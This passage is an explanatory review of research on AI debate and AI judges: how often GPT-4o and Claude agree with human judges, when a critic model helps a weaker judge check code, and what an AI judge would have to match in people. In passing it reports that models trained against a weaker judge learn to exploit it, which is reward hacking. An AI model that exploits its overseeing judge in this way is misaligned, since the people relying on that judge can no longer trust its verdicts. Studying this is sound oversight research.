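The researchers tested this by having GPT-4o judge the debates that people had judged. It agreed with the person 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. The researchers compared these figures with 50%, but two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If a person is right 70% of the time and GPT-4o with a persona is right 77% of the time, they would agree about 61% of the time this way, compared with 58% for GPT-4o without a persona. By this estimate, personas made GPT-4o more accurate but, if anything, less like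 the people it was imitating. After consultancies, however, personas increased agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

A better comparison would be how often two people agree about the same debate. If they agree only 68% of the time, an AI judge could hardly agree with people more often than that.

### When does a critic help a weaker AI judge?

Some researchers study AI judges because developers may use them in practice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

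In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Researchers can use an unaided baseline to see whether the critic has an advantage, but they have to read the judge's reasoning to see whether it checks. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because there were five pairs and both conditions failed together, the study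 can't show whether either would be enough alone.

*When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' own summary, gives an example of each outcome. One program had to build a tree with *n* points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge accepted the program until the critic pointed this out and suggested trying three points and a total of 3. The judge worked out that the total for three points had to be at least 5 and changed its verdict. In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately.

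Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference. That may not hold once models train against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that models learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but that an additional round of debate could make up for this.

### What would have to match?

An AI judge that replaces people in an experiment has to respond to debates as they would, while one used in training only has to give good verdicts. Matching people's final accuracy is only weak evidence that an AI judge responds as they do. It should also start with similar beliefs, get the same questions wrong, and switch from wrong answers to right ones, and from right to wrong, about as often as people do.

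Similar averages can hide differences between the starting beliefs of AI and human judges. With assigned beliefs, Claude averaged 52% before the debate, close to the 48% average for people. But Claude averaged 91% when assigned the true belief and 13% when assigned the false one. Among the people who read debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding figures were about 65% and 28%. People's real beliefs about a topic influence their specific answers much less than the assigned beliefs influenced Claude's.

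If the experimenter plans to use an AI judge's confidence, it should also change in ways similar to people's. Consultancies made both people and Claude less accurate. People also became much more confident, but Claude's average confidence fell from 85 to 81 when it had no assigned belief. An experimenter who tested only Claude would miss the overconfidence that makes consultancy risky for people.

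Checking whether AI judges match people takes a large human experiment. An experimenter would need roughly 175 initially wrong judges of each kind to compare how often debate corrects them to within about 10 percentage points. If half of the people start out wrong, the experimenter would need to recruit 350 people. The result would apply only to similar questions and debaters. It could also stop applying if developers trained the debaters against the AI judge. The debaters would learn that judge's weaknesses, such as Gemma's preference for the first argument, which people may not share.

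AI judges are already useful for preparing human experiments. They can help find questions with obvious answers, compare prompts, or select arguments to test, as Liu and colleagues did with their manipulative speeches. A mistake here wastes some of the participants' time, but the experimenter still measures the gain in people.
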